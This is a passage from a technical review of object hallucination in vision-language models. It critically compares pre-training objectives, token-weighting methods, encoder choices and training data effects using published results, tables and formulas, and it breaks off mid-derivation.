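On COCO, adding ObjMLM to captioning on CC3M reduced the share of captions with a hallucination from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative reduction of 17.4%. That is about 95 fewer such captions out of 5,000. The drop is about three standard errors of the difference, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. The other reductions are less certain, at about one standard error on COCO with Visual Genome and less than two on the NoCaps images with CC3M.

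When Dai and colleagues replaced ObjMLM with ordinary 15% masking, hallucination on COCO fell by only 1.7%, or about nine captions. This control also adds a second loss on the same data, so the extra training alone doesn't explain ObjMLM's effect. They suggest that ObjMLM constrains the model to name only visible objects. A simpler explanation is that random masking mostly hides words the model can predict without the image, as it did in LXMERT.

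ObjMLM also seems to correct different errors than captioning pre-training does. Captioning pre-training mainly helped with unfamiliar objects, while ObjMLM had its clearest effect on familiar ones, where associations between words are a more likely cause of error.

### The same list for training and scoring

ObjMLM gives extra training on the words in the COCO and NoCaps category lists, and CHAIR measures hallucinations only for objects in those same lists. The model had no access to the test answers, since it trained on other images. But CHAIR can't show whether the model also hallucinates fewer objects outside the lists, such as napkin rings.

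The model could also improve its score by using listed words less often. That can't be the main reason for the improvement on COCO, because CHAIR-i, the share of object mentions that are false, fell from 6.0% to 5.1%. This 15% relative drop is almost as large as the one in CHAIR-s. On NoCaps, CHAIR-i fell only from 8.3% to 8.0%, which is little evidence that mentions became more reliable.

The results therefore support the claim that ObjMLM reduces false mentions of common, listed objects. Testing the broader claim would require masking half of the categories in training and measuring hallucination on the other half. The comparison with 15% masking can't replace this test, because random masking doesn't target the listed words. If ObjMLM helps only with the words it masks, developers could still use it with a longer list.

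### Weighting words during pre-training

Masking needs a list or a rule for choosing words. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Image-Related Tokens Enhances Vision-Language Pre-Training*, use a language model instead. Ordinary captioning trains a vision-language model to predict every word of a caption, but in a sample of 100 web captions they judged only 31.3% of the words to be directly related to the image. One caption they use as an illustration mentions a small house with a front yard and a lawn, then gives its address and sale price.

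Their method, PRIOR, first trains a language model on captions without images. Its probability for each word, $p_{\text{text}}$, determines that word's weight $a_k$ in the captioning loss:

$$a_k = 1-p_{\text{text}}(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})$$

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{K\,a_k}{\sum_j a_j}\,\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},x)$$

The fraction keeps the average weight at 1. With the probabilities assumed earlier for "a black dog asleep on a red sofa", the weight is 0.53 for "on", 1.20 for "sofa" and 1.32 for "black".

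This also changes what a perfect learner would predict. Ignoring the rescaling within each caption, its probability for a word becomes proportional to $p(w\mid x)\,(1-p_{\text{text}}(w))$, where both terms also depend on the preceding words. In the keyboard example, the lead of "mouse" over "stapler" shrinks from 6:1 to about 4:1, so the method removes a little of the language prior.

The effect is much stronger for words that the text makes nearly certain. If "of" follows "a plate" 95% of the time and many rare words share the other 5%, the best probability for "of" falls to about 49%. Squaring the weights would lower it to about 5%. This may be one reason Chen and colleagues got worse results when they raised the weights to the second or fourth power.

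They tested PRIOR on a model with a frozen CLIP encoder and a frozen 3-billion-parameter language model. Pre-training changed only the small network that connects the two. After 20 steps of instruction tuning, these were the POPE scores, averaged over two runs:

| Pre-training loss | POPE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning | 68.7 |
| Captioning and matching | 68.9 |
| Captioning and contrastive | 67.5 |
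| Captioning, rare words weighted more | 70.4 |
| Captioning, words weighted by CLIP's attention | 73.4 |
| PRIOR | 75.0 |

Adding a matching or contrastive loss hardly changed the score, as in Dai and colleagues' ablation. Unlike theirs, though, this matching loss pulled the image's summary vector towards the caption's vector and involved no yes/no classification. Weighting words by CLIP's attention gave most of PRIOR's gain. PRIOR also needed a good text model. With an 8-billion-parameter language model not trained on captions, it scored 68.6, no better than ordinary captioning.

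These models were poor at the task. If the scores are F1, the usual measure, a model that always answers "yes" gets 66.7. Ordinary captioning scored only two points above that, so PRIOR may have helped partly by making the model answer "no" more often. In models without a separate vision encoder, the best scores were 66.61 for ordinary captioning and 66.70 for PRIOR, about what constant "yes" answers would produce. With the encoder, the gain lasted through longer instruction tuning. After 1,000 steps, ordinary captioning scored 70.3 and PRIOR scored 77.1. But LLaVA-1.5 scores well above both, and nobody has shown that the gain would hold in a fully trained model.

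PRIOR also gives more weight to words that a text model predicts poorly, whether or not the image shows them. In a caption about a ceramic vase by an artisan named Mikhail Vorontsov, "ceramic" got a score of 0.55 and "Mikhail" 0.98. The image doesn't reveal the name, so the higher weight trains the model more strongly to make it up.

Comparing predictions with and without the image should avoid this problem, since the image barely changes the probability of "Mikhail". *Seeing the Image* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) weights words by the difference between the two predictions, and *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses a similar measure to select training examples and words. *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) instead trains the model's attention to fall on the relevant parts of the image, but this method was tested on geometry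 and pointing tasks.

### Weighting words during fine-tuning

The most surprising result comes from Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*. They compare a word's probability given the image $x$ with its probability given a very noisy copy $x'$:

$$d(w)=\frac{p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid x')}{\max\big[p(w\mid x),\,p(w\mid x')\big]}$$

A word whose probability is 0.6 with the image and 0.3 with the noisy copy has a $d$ of 0.5, and they call it image-positive. A word that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has a $d$ of −0.5 and is image-negative, because the clean image makes it less likely. Words between −0.25 and 0.25 are image-invariant. (The method works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

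In LLaVA-1.5's descriptions of 500 COCO images, about 95% of hallucinations were within three tokens of an invariant token. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that these hallucinations come from the language side of the model. But most tokens in the descriptions are invariant. Even if only half were, and they were spread at random, about 98% of all words would be within three tokens of an invariant one, so the 95% figure doesn't distinguish hallucinations from correct words.

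Their training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned several LVLMs and, halfway through, began to give more weight to either image-negative or image-positive words. The change was mild, since no word could get more than about 1.65 times the weight of another in the same text. Each cell shows CHAIR-s, then the share of real objects mentioned, both in percent:

| Model and fine-tuning data | Ordinary loss | More weight on image-positive | More weight on image-negative |
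|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Instruct 150k | 57.0 / 78.7 | 52.2 / 79.3 | 48.8 / 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Detail 23k | 54.2 / 78.3 | 56.8 / 78.6 | 51.2 / 78.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, Detail 23k | 54.6 / 77.3 | 52.4 / 77.8 | 51.0 / 76.6 |
| PaliGemma-3B, Detail 23k | 51.0 / 76.3 | 52.8 / 79.1 | 47.8 / 74.4 |
| Bunny-8B, SVIT 71k | 44.4 / 74.4 | 44.0 / 75.9 | 40.4 / 73.5 |

Giving more weight to image-negative words lowered CHAIR-s in all five settings, and the descriptions stayed about the same length. Giving more weight to image-positive words made the models mention more objects that were in the image, also in all five settings. Hallucination increased in only two of them, though Shen and colleagues conclude that this weighting increases it.

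The largest drop, from 57.0% to 48.8%, probably overstates the effect. With the ordinary loss, removing a random 10% of the same training data lowered CHAIR-s to 52.8%, and removing a random 20% lowered it to 50.4%. Random removal should not improve grounding, and each score comes from a single training run, so the 57.0% was probably high by chance. The other four drops, of three to four points, are each close to one standard error if the test used 500 images, as the rounding of the scores suggests. Their consistency is the best evidence for a real effect.

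Shen and colleagues explain the effect by noting that most image-negative words do not name objects, so giving them more weight leaves less for the words that do, and some of the objects named in the training texts may not be in the images. This would also explain why the models mentioned slightly fewer real objects in four of the five settings. Removing the 10% of training examples that depended most on the image lowered CHAIR-s further, to 44.4%, and the share of real objects mentioned to 76.9%.

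PRIOR overlaps with Shen and colleagues' method, although it seems to do the opposite because it favours words that need the image. Suppose a caption mentions a stapler that looks like a mouse. Given only the text, "stapler" has a probability of 1%, so PRIOR gives it nearly full weight. If the image raises the probability of "mouse" and halves that of "stapler", then "stapler" is also image-negative, and Shen and colleagues' method gives it more weight too. Both methods also put less weight on words that are easy to predict from the text and whose probability the image barely changes.

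The training data and the tests also differ. PRIOR uses web captions, where most words have nothing to do with the image, while the fine-tuning texts are long answers about images. A model that learns to attend more to objects could do better on POPE's questions and worse on CHAIR. PaliGemma's results suggest this, since with more weight on image-positive words it mentioned more of the real objects, but more of its descriptions contained a false one.

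## Contrastive and captioning encoders inside large vision-language models

Dai and colleagues could train one small captioning model with each objective in turn and count its false objects. Today's LVLMs don't allow quite the same experiment, because nearly all of them learn to write by next-word prediction. Developers train the language model this way on text, then on captions and answers once they connect it to a vision encoder, so every such LVLM gets a great deal of captioning training. These LVLMs differ mainly in how the vision encoder learned before the connection, which is usually by contrastive training, captioning or both.

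### Four routes to a vision encoder

| Route | Examples | Parts that developers discard before building the LVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | CLIP, SigLIP | text encoder |
| Captioning | CapPa, OpenVision 2 | text decoder |
| Both | CoCa, OpenVision, SigLIP 2 | text encoder and text decoder |
| Trained together with the language model | Kimi K3 | none |

CoCa (2022) uses one text network for both the contrastive and captioning losses. The lower layers process the text alone and produce the vector for the contrastive loss, while the upper layers bring in the image and predict the words. SigLIP 2 (2025) keeps SigLIP's yes/no loss and adds a captioning decoder. The encoder in Kimi K3 (2026) starts from random weights and is trained only together with the language model. A few models, such as Gemma 4, have no separate encoder and pass the image patches almost directly to the language model.

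In the first three routes, only the encoder's patch vectors reach the language model, so CLIP's failure to detect false objects in a caption matters to an LVLM only if those vectors have the same weakness. Some recipes freeze the encoder during later training, which preserves what it learned from its original objective. Others update it through next-word prediction, so even a CLIP encoder gets some captioning training before the LVLM is tested.

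### The first closely matched comparison

Tschannen and colleagues compared contrastive and captioning encoders in 2023, before most LVLM research. They trained both kinds on the same billion web images with their original text, for 9 billion examples each. The computing time per example differed by about 2%. They then froze each encoder and trained a new decoder on top to write captions, answer questions and classify images.

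The captioning encoder here is CapPa, which learned mostly by parallel prediction. OpenAI's own CLIP models are included for comparison. COCO and Flickr30K scores are CIDEr, and the rest are accuracies in percent:

| Encoder | COCO | Flickr30K | VQAv2 questions | GQA questions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, contrastive | 116.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 | 54.8 | 81.4 |
| ViT-B/16, captioning | 117.9 | 80.5 | 68.3 | 55.7 | 81.3 |
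| ViT-B/16, OpenAI CLIP | 118.4 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 57.5 | 81.6 |
| ViT-L/14, contrastive | 123.2 | 85.5 | 68.5 | 55.3 | 84.7 |
| ViT-L/14, captioning | 125.8 | 89.3 | 70.9 | 58.3 | 84.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI CLIP | 124.4 | 87.1 | 70.4 | 58.7 | 84.8 |

Trained on the same data, the captioning encoder gave better captions and answers than the contrastive one, and classification was about the same. Its lead was larger for the bigger encoder. But OpenAI's CLIP, which is also contrastive, did better than this contrastive encoder on all four captioning and question-answering tests at both sizes, and the smaller CLIP beat the captioning encoder on COCO and GQA. OpenAI had used different image-text pairs and more training examples (12.8 billion), so those choices mattered about as much as the objective.

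None of these tests measured hallucination. The closest was the "add" part of SugarCrepe, in which the false caption contains an extra detail. CapPa chose the true caption 99.1% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the matched contrastive model. Tschannen and colleagues call this strong evidence that captioning gives a model abilities that contrastive training doesn't.

This result is weak evidence about the image encoders, though. CapPa's score relied on its text decoder and the contrastive model's score on its text encoder, both of which LVLM developers discard. A decoder can also do well on such tests through its language prior. On another caption-choosing test, ARO, a captioning model trained without any images got 86.2% of the relations right, compared with 86.6% for one trained with images. SugarCrepe doesn't fully remove this advantage, as BLIP's results with random noise showed.

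### OpenVision with and without the contrastive loss

POPE is a more direct test because it measures the finished LVLM's answers. *OpenVision* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tested purely contrastive encoders, which the earlier comparison of OpenVision with OpenVision 2 left out. Both teams connected their encoders to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using two training recipes, LLaVA-1.5 and Open-LLaVA-Next. LLaVA-1.5 keeps the encoder frozen, while Open-LLaVA-Next trains it along with everything else, on more instruction data and with larger inputs.

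These are the POPE scores for encoders of the same size (ViT-L/14) and a base image size of 224 pixels:

| Encoder | Objective | Training text | LLaVA-1.5 | Open-LLaVA-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp CLIP | contrastive | web | 83.0 | 86.2 |
| OpenAI CLIP | contrastive | web | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| MetaCLIP | contrastive | web | 85.4 | 86.8 |
| OpenVision | both | web and machine-written | 86.4 | 87.8 |
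| OpenVision 2 | captioning | machine-written | 87.1 | 87.6 |

The two OpenVision encoders are nearly tied, with a largest gap of 0.7 points in the table. POPE has about 9,000 questions across its three versions, so if these scores are accuracies, the standard error of a difference is about 0.5 points.

The other changes in OpenVision 2 could still have hidden an effect of the contrastive loss. Its newer captions probably made little difference to POPE scores, since Liu and colleagues got 86.5 with the older captions and 86.6 with the newer ones in separate runs.

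Hiding two-thirds of the image vectors from the decoder mattered more. An encoder whose decoder received all of them scored 84.7, while one whose decoder received 35% scored 86.5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the restriction makes the encoder put more information into each vector. If hiding vectors also added 1.8 points in the full-length run, the encoder trained with captioning alone would have scored about 85.3 without it, a point below OpenVision and about level with OpenAI's CLIP. Nobody has tested whether hiding vectors would also have helped OpenVision, so the comparison can't show that the contrastive loss is useless.

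The lead over OpenAI's CLIP is larger, at 1.4 points for OpenVision and 2.1 for OpenVision 2 with a frozen encoder. But it can't be credited to the captioning loss, because the training data also differ. Even among the contrastive encoders in the table, changing the data moves the score by up to 2.4 points.

The DataComp model helps separate the effect of the training objective from that of the captions. It was trained on the web text of DataComp-1B, the collection that supplied OpenVision's images, and scored 83.0 with a frozen encoder. When Liu and colleagues trained a captioning-only encoder on web text, it scored 82.2. The two training runs differ in other ways, but the scores don't suggest that captioning beats contrastive training on web text. Most of the gain over CLIP may come from the machine-written captions.

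Most of the gaps narrow under Open-LLaVA-Next. OpenVision 2's lead over OpenAI's CLIP falls from 2.1 points to 0.7. Next-word prediction may make up for some of what an encoder lacks, but the larger inputs and extra data could also explain the narrowing if they helped the weaker encoders more.

When Li and colleagues instead removed the captioning decoder from OpenVision and trained with the contrastive loss alone, scores fell on most of their multimodal benchmarks. Together with the OpenVision 2 results, this suggests that adding captioning to contrastive training helps, but that a contrastive loss adds little to captioning. However, most of those benchmarks test skills such as reading text and answering science questions, so the drop is only weak evidence about how captioning affects hallucination.

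Changes unrelated to the objective can shift POPE scores just as much. When Li and colleagues replaced 16-pixel patches with 8-pixel ones, the LVLM's score rose from 82.8 to 85.3 with their smallest encoder and from 85.7 to 87.1 with the next size up, but fell from 87.8 to 87.0 with the size after that. A comparison of two published encoders that differ in patch size and resolution as well as objective is therefore very weak evidence about the effect of the objective.

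### Four objectives on the same data

The most thorough control so far comes from Meta and New York University. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, trained every part of their LVLMs from random weights, including the language model. They pre-trained copies of one 400-million-parameter encoder on the same web images and with the same amount of computing, using four objectives:

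- **Contrastive**, with CLIP's loss.
- **Captioning**, one word after another.
- **Captioning, mostly parallel**, as in CapPa.
- **Self-supervised**, which uses the images without any text. The encoder learns to fill in hidden patches and to give similar vectors to different crops of an image.

Brown and colleagues then trained each encoder jointly with the language model, on captions that a larger model had written for the same images. A fifth encoder skipped pre-training and started at this stage. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every LVLM the same total compute, so the encoder without pre-training got more joint training.

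After instruction tuning, they averaged the scores from 16 question-answering benchmarks. The ImageNet column shows how well a simple classifier worked on each encoder before it joined the language model:

| Encoder pre-training | ImageNet (%) | Average, 1.7B language model | Average, 4B language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Contrastive | 73.0 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
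| Captioning | 72.0 | 48.3 | 46.6 |
| Captioning, mostly parallel | 69.6 | 47.2 | not tested |
| Self-supervised | 61.5 | 49.3 | 48.1 |

With the smaller language model, all five encoders score within about two points of one another, and the contrastive encoder falls between the two captioning encoders. The self-supervised encoder scores slightly higher than the others despite being the worst at ImageNet classification, so classification accuracy doesn't predict how useful an encoder will be in an LVLM.

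With the larger language model, every pre-trained encoder scored three to five points below the untrained one. Part of this gap is probably due to pre-training taking 27% of the total budget, compared with 15% in the smaller LVLMs, which left less for joint training. Results in the smaller LVLMs also worsened when pre-training took more than 15%. The objective again made little difference, with the contrastive and captioning encoders scoring 0.1 points apart.

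The encoder without pre-training still learned from language. It was trained entirely by next-word prediction on text about images, which is the captioning objective with a large language model as the decoder. These results suggest that this training is enough by itself and that a separate pre-training stage adds little, whatever its objective.

All the pre-trained encoders in the table also went through joint training, which probably reduced many of the differences between them. When Brown and colleagues froze the contrastive encoder instead, the average fell from 47.5 to 45.5. The biggest drop was in reading text and charts.

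Giving the contrastive encoder more pre-training didn't help either, even when that pre-training wasn't counted in the budget. As pre-training increased more than sixfold, the encoder's ImageNet accuracy with a more thorough classifier rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the LVLM's average score fell from 43.2 to 41.6. An LVLM whose encoder started untrained reached 43.5 after the same joint training. Another experiment started from a language model already trained on text, as most developers do, and the contrastive encoder fell behind the untrained one.

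Brown and colleagues point out one important limit of these experiments. Their encoders were trained on the same images in both stages, while a released encoder may have been trained on far more. SigLIP 2, for example, was trained on 40 billion image-text examples, and an LVLM might benefit from that wider exposure to unusual objects.

### Did any of the tests measure hallucination?

The 16 benchmarks do not include POPE, CHAIR or any other benchmark designed to measure hallucination. The closest is a subtask of MME, one of the general benchmarks, that tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the image. It is one of ten MME subtasks in the average, so its weight is 1/160. Two LVLMs with the same average could therefore have very different rates of false "yes" answers.

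Brown and colleagues also ran SugarCrepe, which is closer to the subject because its false captions include wrong and extra objects. They did this before instruction tuning, by checking which caption the LVLM considered more probable. As a control, they repeated the test with an unrelated image. These are the results with the 1.7-billion-parameter language model, in percent:

| Encoder pre-training | Replaced object | Added object | All replacements and swaps | Same, with an unrelated image |
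|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 95.5 | 78.9 | 64.7 |
| Contrastive | 78.2 | 96.1 | 78.8 | 64.7 |
| Captioning | 78.3 | 95.5 | 78.4 | 64.3 |
| Captioning, mostly parallel | 76.6 | 95.8 | 78.9 | 64.4 |
| Self-supervised | 78.8 | 96.0 | 79.9 | 65.1 |
| No encoder at all | 79.7 | 95.9 | 79.5 | 66.8 |

The encoders hardly differ. On added objects, the contrastive encoder is within 0.6 points of both captioning encoders, although CapPa had beaten a contrastive model by 17 points on the whole "add" part. Here, every LVLM scores captions the same way, with its language model. CapPa's large lead therefore seems to have come from how the two models scored text, and perhaps very little from their encoders.

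SugarCrepe is not sensitive enough to settle the question, though. Brown and colleagues left the items with added objects and attributes out of their averages because models can answer them from the text alone. Even on the replacement and swap items, an LVLM given the wrong image answers correctly almost two-thirds of the time.

The last row of the table is an even stronger reason for caution. An LVLM with no encoder, whose language model processed the image patches directly, did as well as the others. It was clearly worse on the question-answering benchmarks, for instance 39.0 compared with 44.4 in a shorter training run, and enlarging its language model by the encoder's 400 million parameters did not close the gap. Since the test in the table did not detect the loss of the whole encoder, it is unlikely to detect a change in how the encoder was trained.

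### Encoders that lead to different errors

Two encoders could lead to the same number of errors but of different kinds, which a single average would hide. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, built the benchmark VHBench-10 to check for this. They took 2,000 images with detailed captions and had GPT-4o-mini insert one error into each caption, which gave about 10,000 pairs in ten categories, including object presence, colour, action, position and text. An LVLM makes an error if it assigns the false caption a higher probability per word than the true one.

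The results varied with the encoder. An LVLM with CLIP's encoder did comparatively well at judging whether objects were present. One with DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, did better on colours and actions. One with Vary, whose encoder was trained to read text, made far fewer errors about text than about other things. CLIP's strength on object presence is a little surprising, because its own image-text similarity score is poor at rejecting objects that are not in the image. This is further evidence that the score understates what the image vectors contain.

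Wang and colleagues attribute these patterns to how each encoder was trained. That is plausible for Vary, but the encoders also differ in training images, architecture and size, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of the objective. The test also compares the probabilities of whole captions, as SugarCrepe does, so the language prior affects the results.

They also measured POPE, using the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with one encoder at a time. Precision and recall make it possible to work out how often each LVLM said "yes" to absent objects. SAM's encoder had learned to outline objects. AutoHallusion, in the last column, uses images created to conflict with what a model expects. All the numbers are percentages:

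| Encoder | POPE accuracy | "Yes" to present objects | "Yes" to absent objects | AutoHallusion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.7 | 81 | 6 | 44.3 |
| DINOv2 | 87.7 | 83 | 7 | 41.5 |
| SAM | 80.6 | 86 | 24 | 45.9 |
| Vary | 74.2 | 87 | 39 | 46.0 |

LVLMs using CLIP and DINOv2 were equally accurate at identifying which objects were present, even though DINOv2 was pre-trained without text and so had no contrastive or captioning loss on image-text pairs. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' results for the self-supervised encoder. Both studies suggest that an encoder can learn to recognise objects from images alone, and that later training can connect those objects with words.

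Encoders can still make a big difference to hallucination. With the same language model and training recipe, the LVLM answered "yes" for 39% of absent objects when it used Vary's encoder and 6% when it used CLIP. It also answered "yes" slightly more often for present objects with Vary's encoder. The extra false answers must therefore come from what the encoder supplies or how easily the language model can use it. An encoder trained to read text probably passes on little about other objects, and the language model then seems to answer "yes" by default.

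The order is almost reversed on AutoHallusion. SAM and Vary, which had the worst POPE scores, score slightly higher than CLIP, and DINOv2 comes last. This may not mean much, because the two benchmarks use very different images and all four AutoHallusion scores are low. Still, an encoder with a good POPE score won't necessarily reduce hallucination on unusual images.

Combining encoders helped a little, perhaps because they contain partly different information. When Wang and colleagues summed the vectors of CLIP and two other encoders, POPE accuracy was 88.9%. Adding SAM raised it to 89.6%, although SAM did poorly by itself. Their own method, VisionWeaver, which weights six encoders differently for each image, scored 89.5%, no better than the sum of four encoders.

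### Contrastive training for the answers

Contrastive training can also replace next-word prediction in the LVLM itself. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers questions by predicting a vector for the answer instead of its words. A frozen vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a predictor network combines these with the question to produce a single vector. A text encoder turns the correct answer into a vector as well. Training uses InfoNCE, the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP's, to bring the two vectors together and push the predicted vector away from the other answers in the batch. A separate decoder can turn the predicted vector into words, but it takes no part in the main training. Unlike CLIP, the model receives the question before it reduces the image to one vector, as does the contrastive version of LLaVA that did well on the left/right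 test.

The choice of loss also changes how the model treats common answers. With question $q$, image $x$ and answer $t$, the optimal score follows from the same argument as for CLIP:

$$\frac{s(x,q,t)}{\tau} = \log\frac{p(t \mid x,q)}{p(t)} + \text{a term that is the same for every answer}$$

Suppose that "yes" is one and a half times as common as "no" among the training answers. For an unclear image, a perfect next-word predictor might give "yes" 55% and "no" 45%, and so answer "yes". Dividing each by its relative frequency gives about 37 for "yes" and 45 for "no", so the contrastive model would answer "no". This could reduce a general bias toward "yes", but it would not remove the association between forks and dining tables, because that association affects $p(t \mid x,q)$ and the formula divides only by $p(t)$, the overall frequency of the answer.

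On POPE, VL-JEPA selects the candidate answer whose vector is closest to its prediction. Its accuracy was 85.7%, close to the 85.9% that Chen and colleagues quote for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has more than four times as many parameters. SmolVLM-2B, which is closer to VL-JEPA in size, scored 87.5%. On a newer version of the benchmark, POPEv2, VL-JEPA scored 86.3%, compared with 88.8% for SmolVLM-2B and 91.3% for Qwen2-VL-2B. These scores show that a model trained contrastively can answer yes/no questions competently. They do not show that contrastive training leads to fewer hallucinations than next-word prediction, because the models also differ in their encoders and training data.

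Chen and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of the two kinds of training, but it didn't include POPE. Both models used the same frozen encoder, data and number of training steps. The contrastive model had a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor, and the word-generating model had a 1-billion-parameter language model. After 15 million examples, the contrastive model had a CIDEr score of 14.8 on video captions and the word-generating model had 7.1. In video classification, the right label was among the contrastive model's top five choices 41.0% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the word-generating model.

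The contrastively trained model clearly learned faster here. But both CIDEr scores are very low, and neither model had trained on the captions in the test collections, so much of the difference could be in wording. CIDEr is also a poor measure of whether one model invented more objects. The advantage may shrink with more training, since 15 million examples is far fewer than the billions used for the full VL-JEPA.

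Another of their experiments raises doubts about whether the mismatched answers help with question answering. With the text encoder frozen, they replaced the contrastive loss with one that only pulls the prediction towards the correct answer. Average question-answering accuracy rose from 44.3% to 46.6%, while classification and retrieval got much worse. The mismatched answers seem to matter most when the model has to pick one text or video from a large set, which is also what contrastive training rewards in CLIP.

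POPE also doesn't test VL-JEPA's decoder, the part of the model most likely to hallucinate. The decoder writes descriptions from the predicted vector, without access to the image. If that vector represents a laid table but not whether there is a fork, the decoder has to rely on its language prior to decide whether to mention one. An ordinary LVLM can attend to the image patches again before each word. A CHAIR test of VL-JEPA's longer descriptions would show whether this difference affects hallucination, but Chen and colleagues tested object hallucination only with questions.

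## How the amount, quality and domain of pre-training data matter

In the encoder comparisons, changing the training captions affected POPE scores more than removing the contrastive loss did. Data should have an even larger effect on a decoder, because the captioning objective trains it to reproduce whatever its training texts contain. A larger dataset can therefore increase hallucination if its texts describe the images less accurately.

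### Short descriptions of single details

Dai and colleagues pre-trained one copy of their captioning model on CC3M and another on Visual Genome, both with the ordinary captioning loss. CC3M has one web text per image, while Visual Genome has far fewer images but many short descriptions that people wrote for each. For one photograph of a marina, COCO has captions such as "Several boats docked at a floating dock at a marina", and Visual Genome has "A dock in a city" and "The water is calm".

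| Captioning pre-training | COCO: CHAIR-s (%) | COCO: CHAIR-i (%) | NoCaps: CIDEr | NoCaps: CHAIR-s (%) | NoCaps: CHAIR-i (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 11.6 | 6.4 | 59.8 | 33.5 | 24.2 |
| Visual Genome | 9.8 | 5.5 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 9.0 |
| CC3M | 10.9 | 6.0 | 92.1 | 14.5 | 8.3 |

Pre-training on Visual Genome gave the lowest CHAIR-s on both COCO and NoCaps, although it hardly raised CIDEr. Its lead over CC3M is just under two standard errors on COCO and less than one on NoCaps, so the safer conclusion is that the two datasets did about equally well on CHAIR-s.

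Dai and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement over the baseline. The model first learns to describe parts of an image accurately, then learns from COCO to combine them into one sentence. Its captions also become more cautious, naming 0.08 fewer objects on average on COCO and 0.24 fewer on NoCaps. For example, the baseline described a printer as a pair of scissors, while this model called it "a large black machine."

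Caution can't explain the gain on NoCaps, because the model must have named slightly more real objects than the baseline. Its CHAIR-s of 13.9% means at least 0.139 false mentions per caption. These were 9.0% of all its mentions, so it named at least 1.54 objects per caption. The baseline named 0.24 more, or at least 1.78, and 24.2% of those, or at least 0.43 per caption, were false. False mentions therefore fell by at least 0.29 per caption, more than the 0.24 drop in total mentions. On COCO, the same calculation gives about 0.02 fewer false mentions and 0.06 fewer true ones per caption, or about three real objects lost for each false one avoided.

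The paper lists Visual Genome as having 10,000 images, which appears to be a mistake, because the dataset has about 108,000. Each image has around 50 descriptions, for a total of more than 5 million texts, so Visual Genome has fewer images than CC3M but more texts.

About half of Visual Genome's images also belong to COCO. Unless the researchers removed COCO's test images, the model may have trained on descriptions of some of them. Even if they did, it trained on more images like COCO's. This could explain the lead over CC3M on COCO, but not the large drop on NoCaps, whose images come from a different collection.

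Visual Genome's texts are both shorter and more accurate than web text, since people wrote them to describe the image, so the comparison doesn't show that the shortness is what helps. A fairer test would cut accurate long captions into short ones and train separately on each version, using the same images.

### When more data makes recognition worse

Dai and colleagues doubt that more data alone will solve the problem, because models with large-scale pre-training still hallucinate. In their survey of released models, BLIP Large and OFA Large hallucinated at almost the same rate without CIDEr training, although BLIP had trained on 129 million image-text pairs and OFA on 21 million, plus some image-only and text-only data. The two models' architectures also differ, so this is only weak evidence that the extra data made no difference.

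*Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models* compares versions of the same model trained on different amounts of data. The test is OHD-Caps, in which a model has to pick the true caption from among 28. X-VLM is a model that learns to match texts with parts of images as well as whole ones. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Training images | COCO | Flickr30K | NoCaps | Average |
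|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 14 million | 51.4 | 48.0 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
| BLIP | 129 million | 40.8 | 38.0 | 31.2 | 36.7 |
| X-VLM | 4 million | 46.4 | 35.8 | 34.0 | 38.7 |
| X-VLM | 16 million | 41.8 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 27.7 |

Both models did worse with more data, by 10 to 11 points on average. With 1,500 test images, the drop is about six standard errors, so sampling error doesn't explain it, although each row is a single trained model.

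Noisier text is a plausible cause. BLIP's extra 115 million images come from LAION, a web collection whose texts often describe the image poorly. The BLIP scores come from its matching head, whose training loss counts every web pair as a match, even when the text mentions something that isn't in the image. Training on more such pairs makes the head less likely to treat an object missing from the image as a sign of a mismatch.

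Adding LAION also changed the mix of sources. About 200,000 of BLIP's 14 million images come from COCO and Visual Genome and have human-written captions, and adding LAION reduced their share from about 1.5% to under 0.2%. This could matter because the true captions in OHD-Caps are also human-written. If the smaller share of COCO captions alone explained the drop in BLIP's score, the score should have dropped most on COCO, but it dropped about equally on all three sets. X-VLM's score dropped least on COCO. The smaller share of human-written captions in general could still explain the drop.

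Filtering seems to help on the same test. DFN, a CLIP model trained on 2 billion web pairs that another network had selected for quality, passed the test on 32.9% of images, compared with 19.0% for OpenAI's CLIP of the same size. But when Li and colleagues froze each encoder and connected it to the same language model to make an LVLM, both LVLMs scored 85.0 on POPE. OHD-Caps also doesn't require models to write captions, so the drop for BLIP doesn't show that the version trained on 129 million images would hallucinate more in its own captions.

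### What noisy text teaches each objective

Some web text has nothing to do with its image. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the training pairs have a text drawn at random from $p(t)$, and that $p(t\mid x)$ describes the other pairs. A perfect captioning model then outputs a mixture:

$$p_{\text{noisy}}(t\mid x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p(t\mid x)+\varepsilon\,p(t)$$

Dividing by $p(t)$ gives the ratio that a perfect contrastive model learns:

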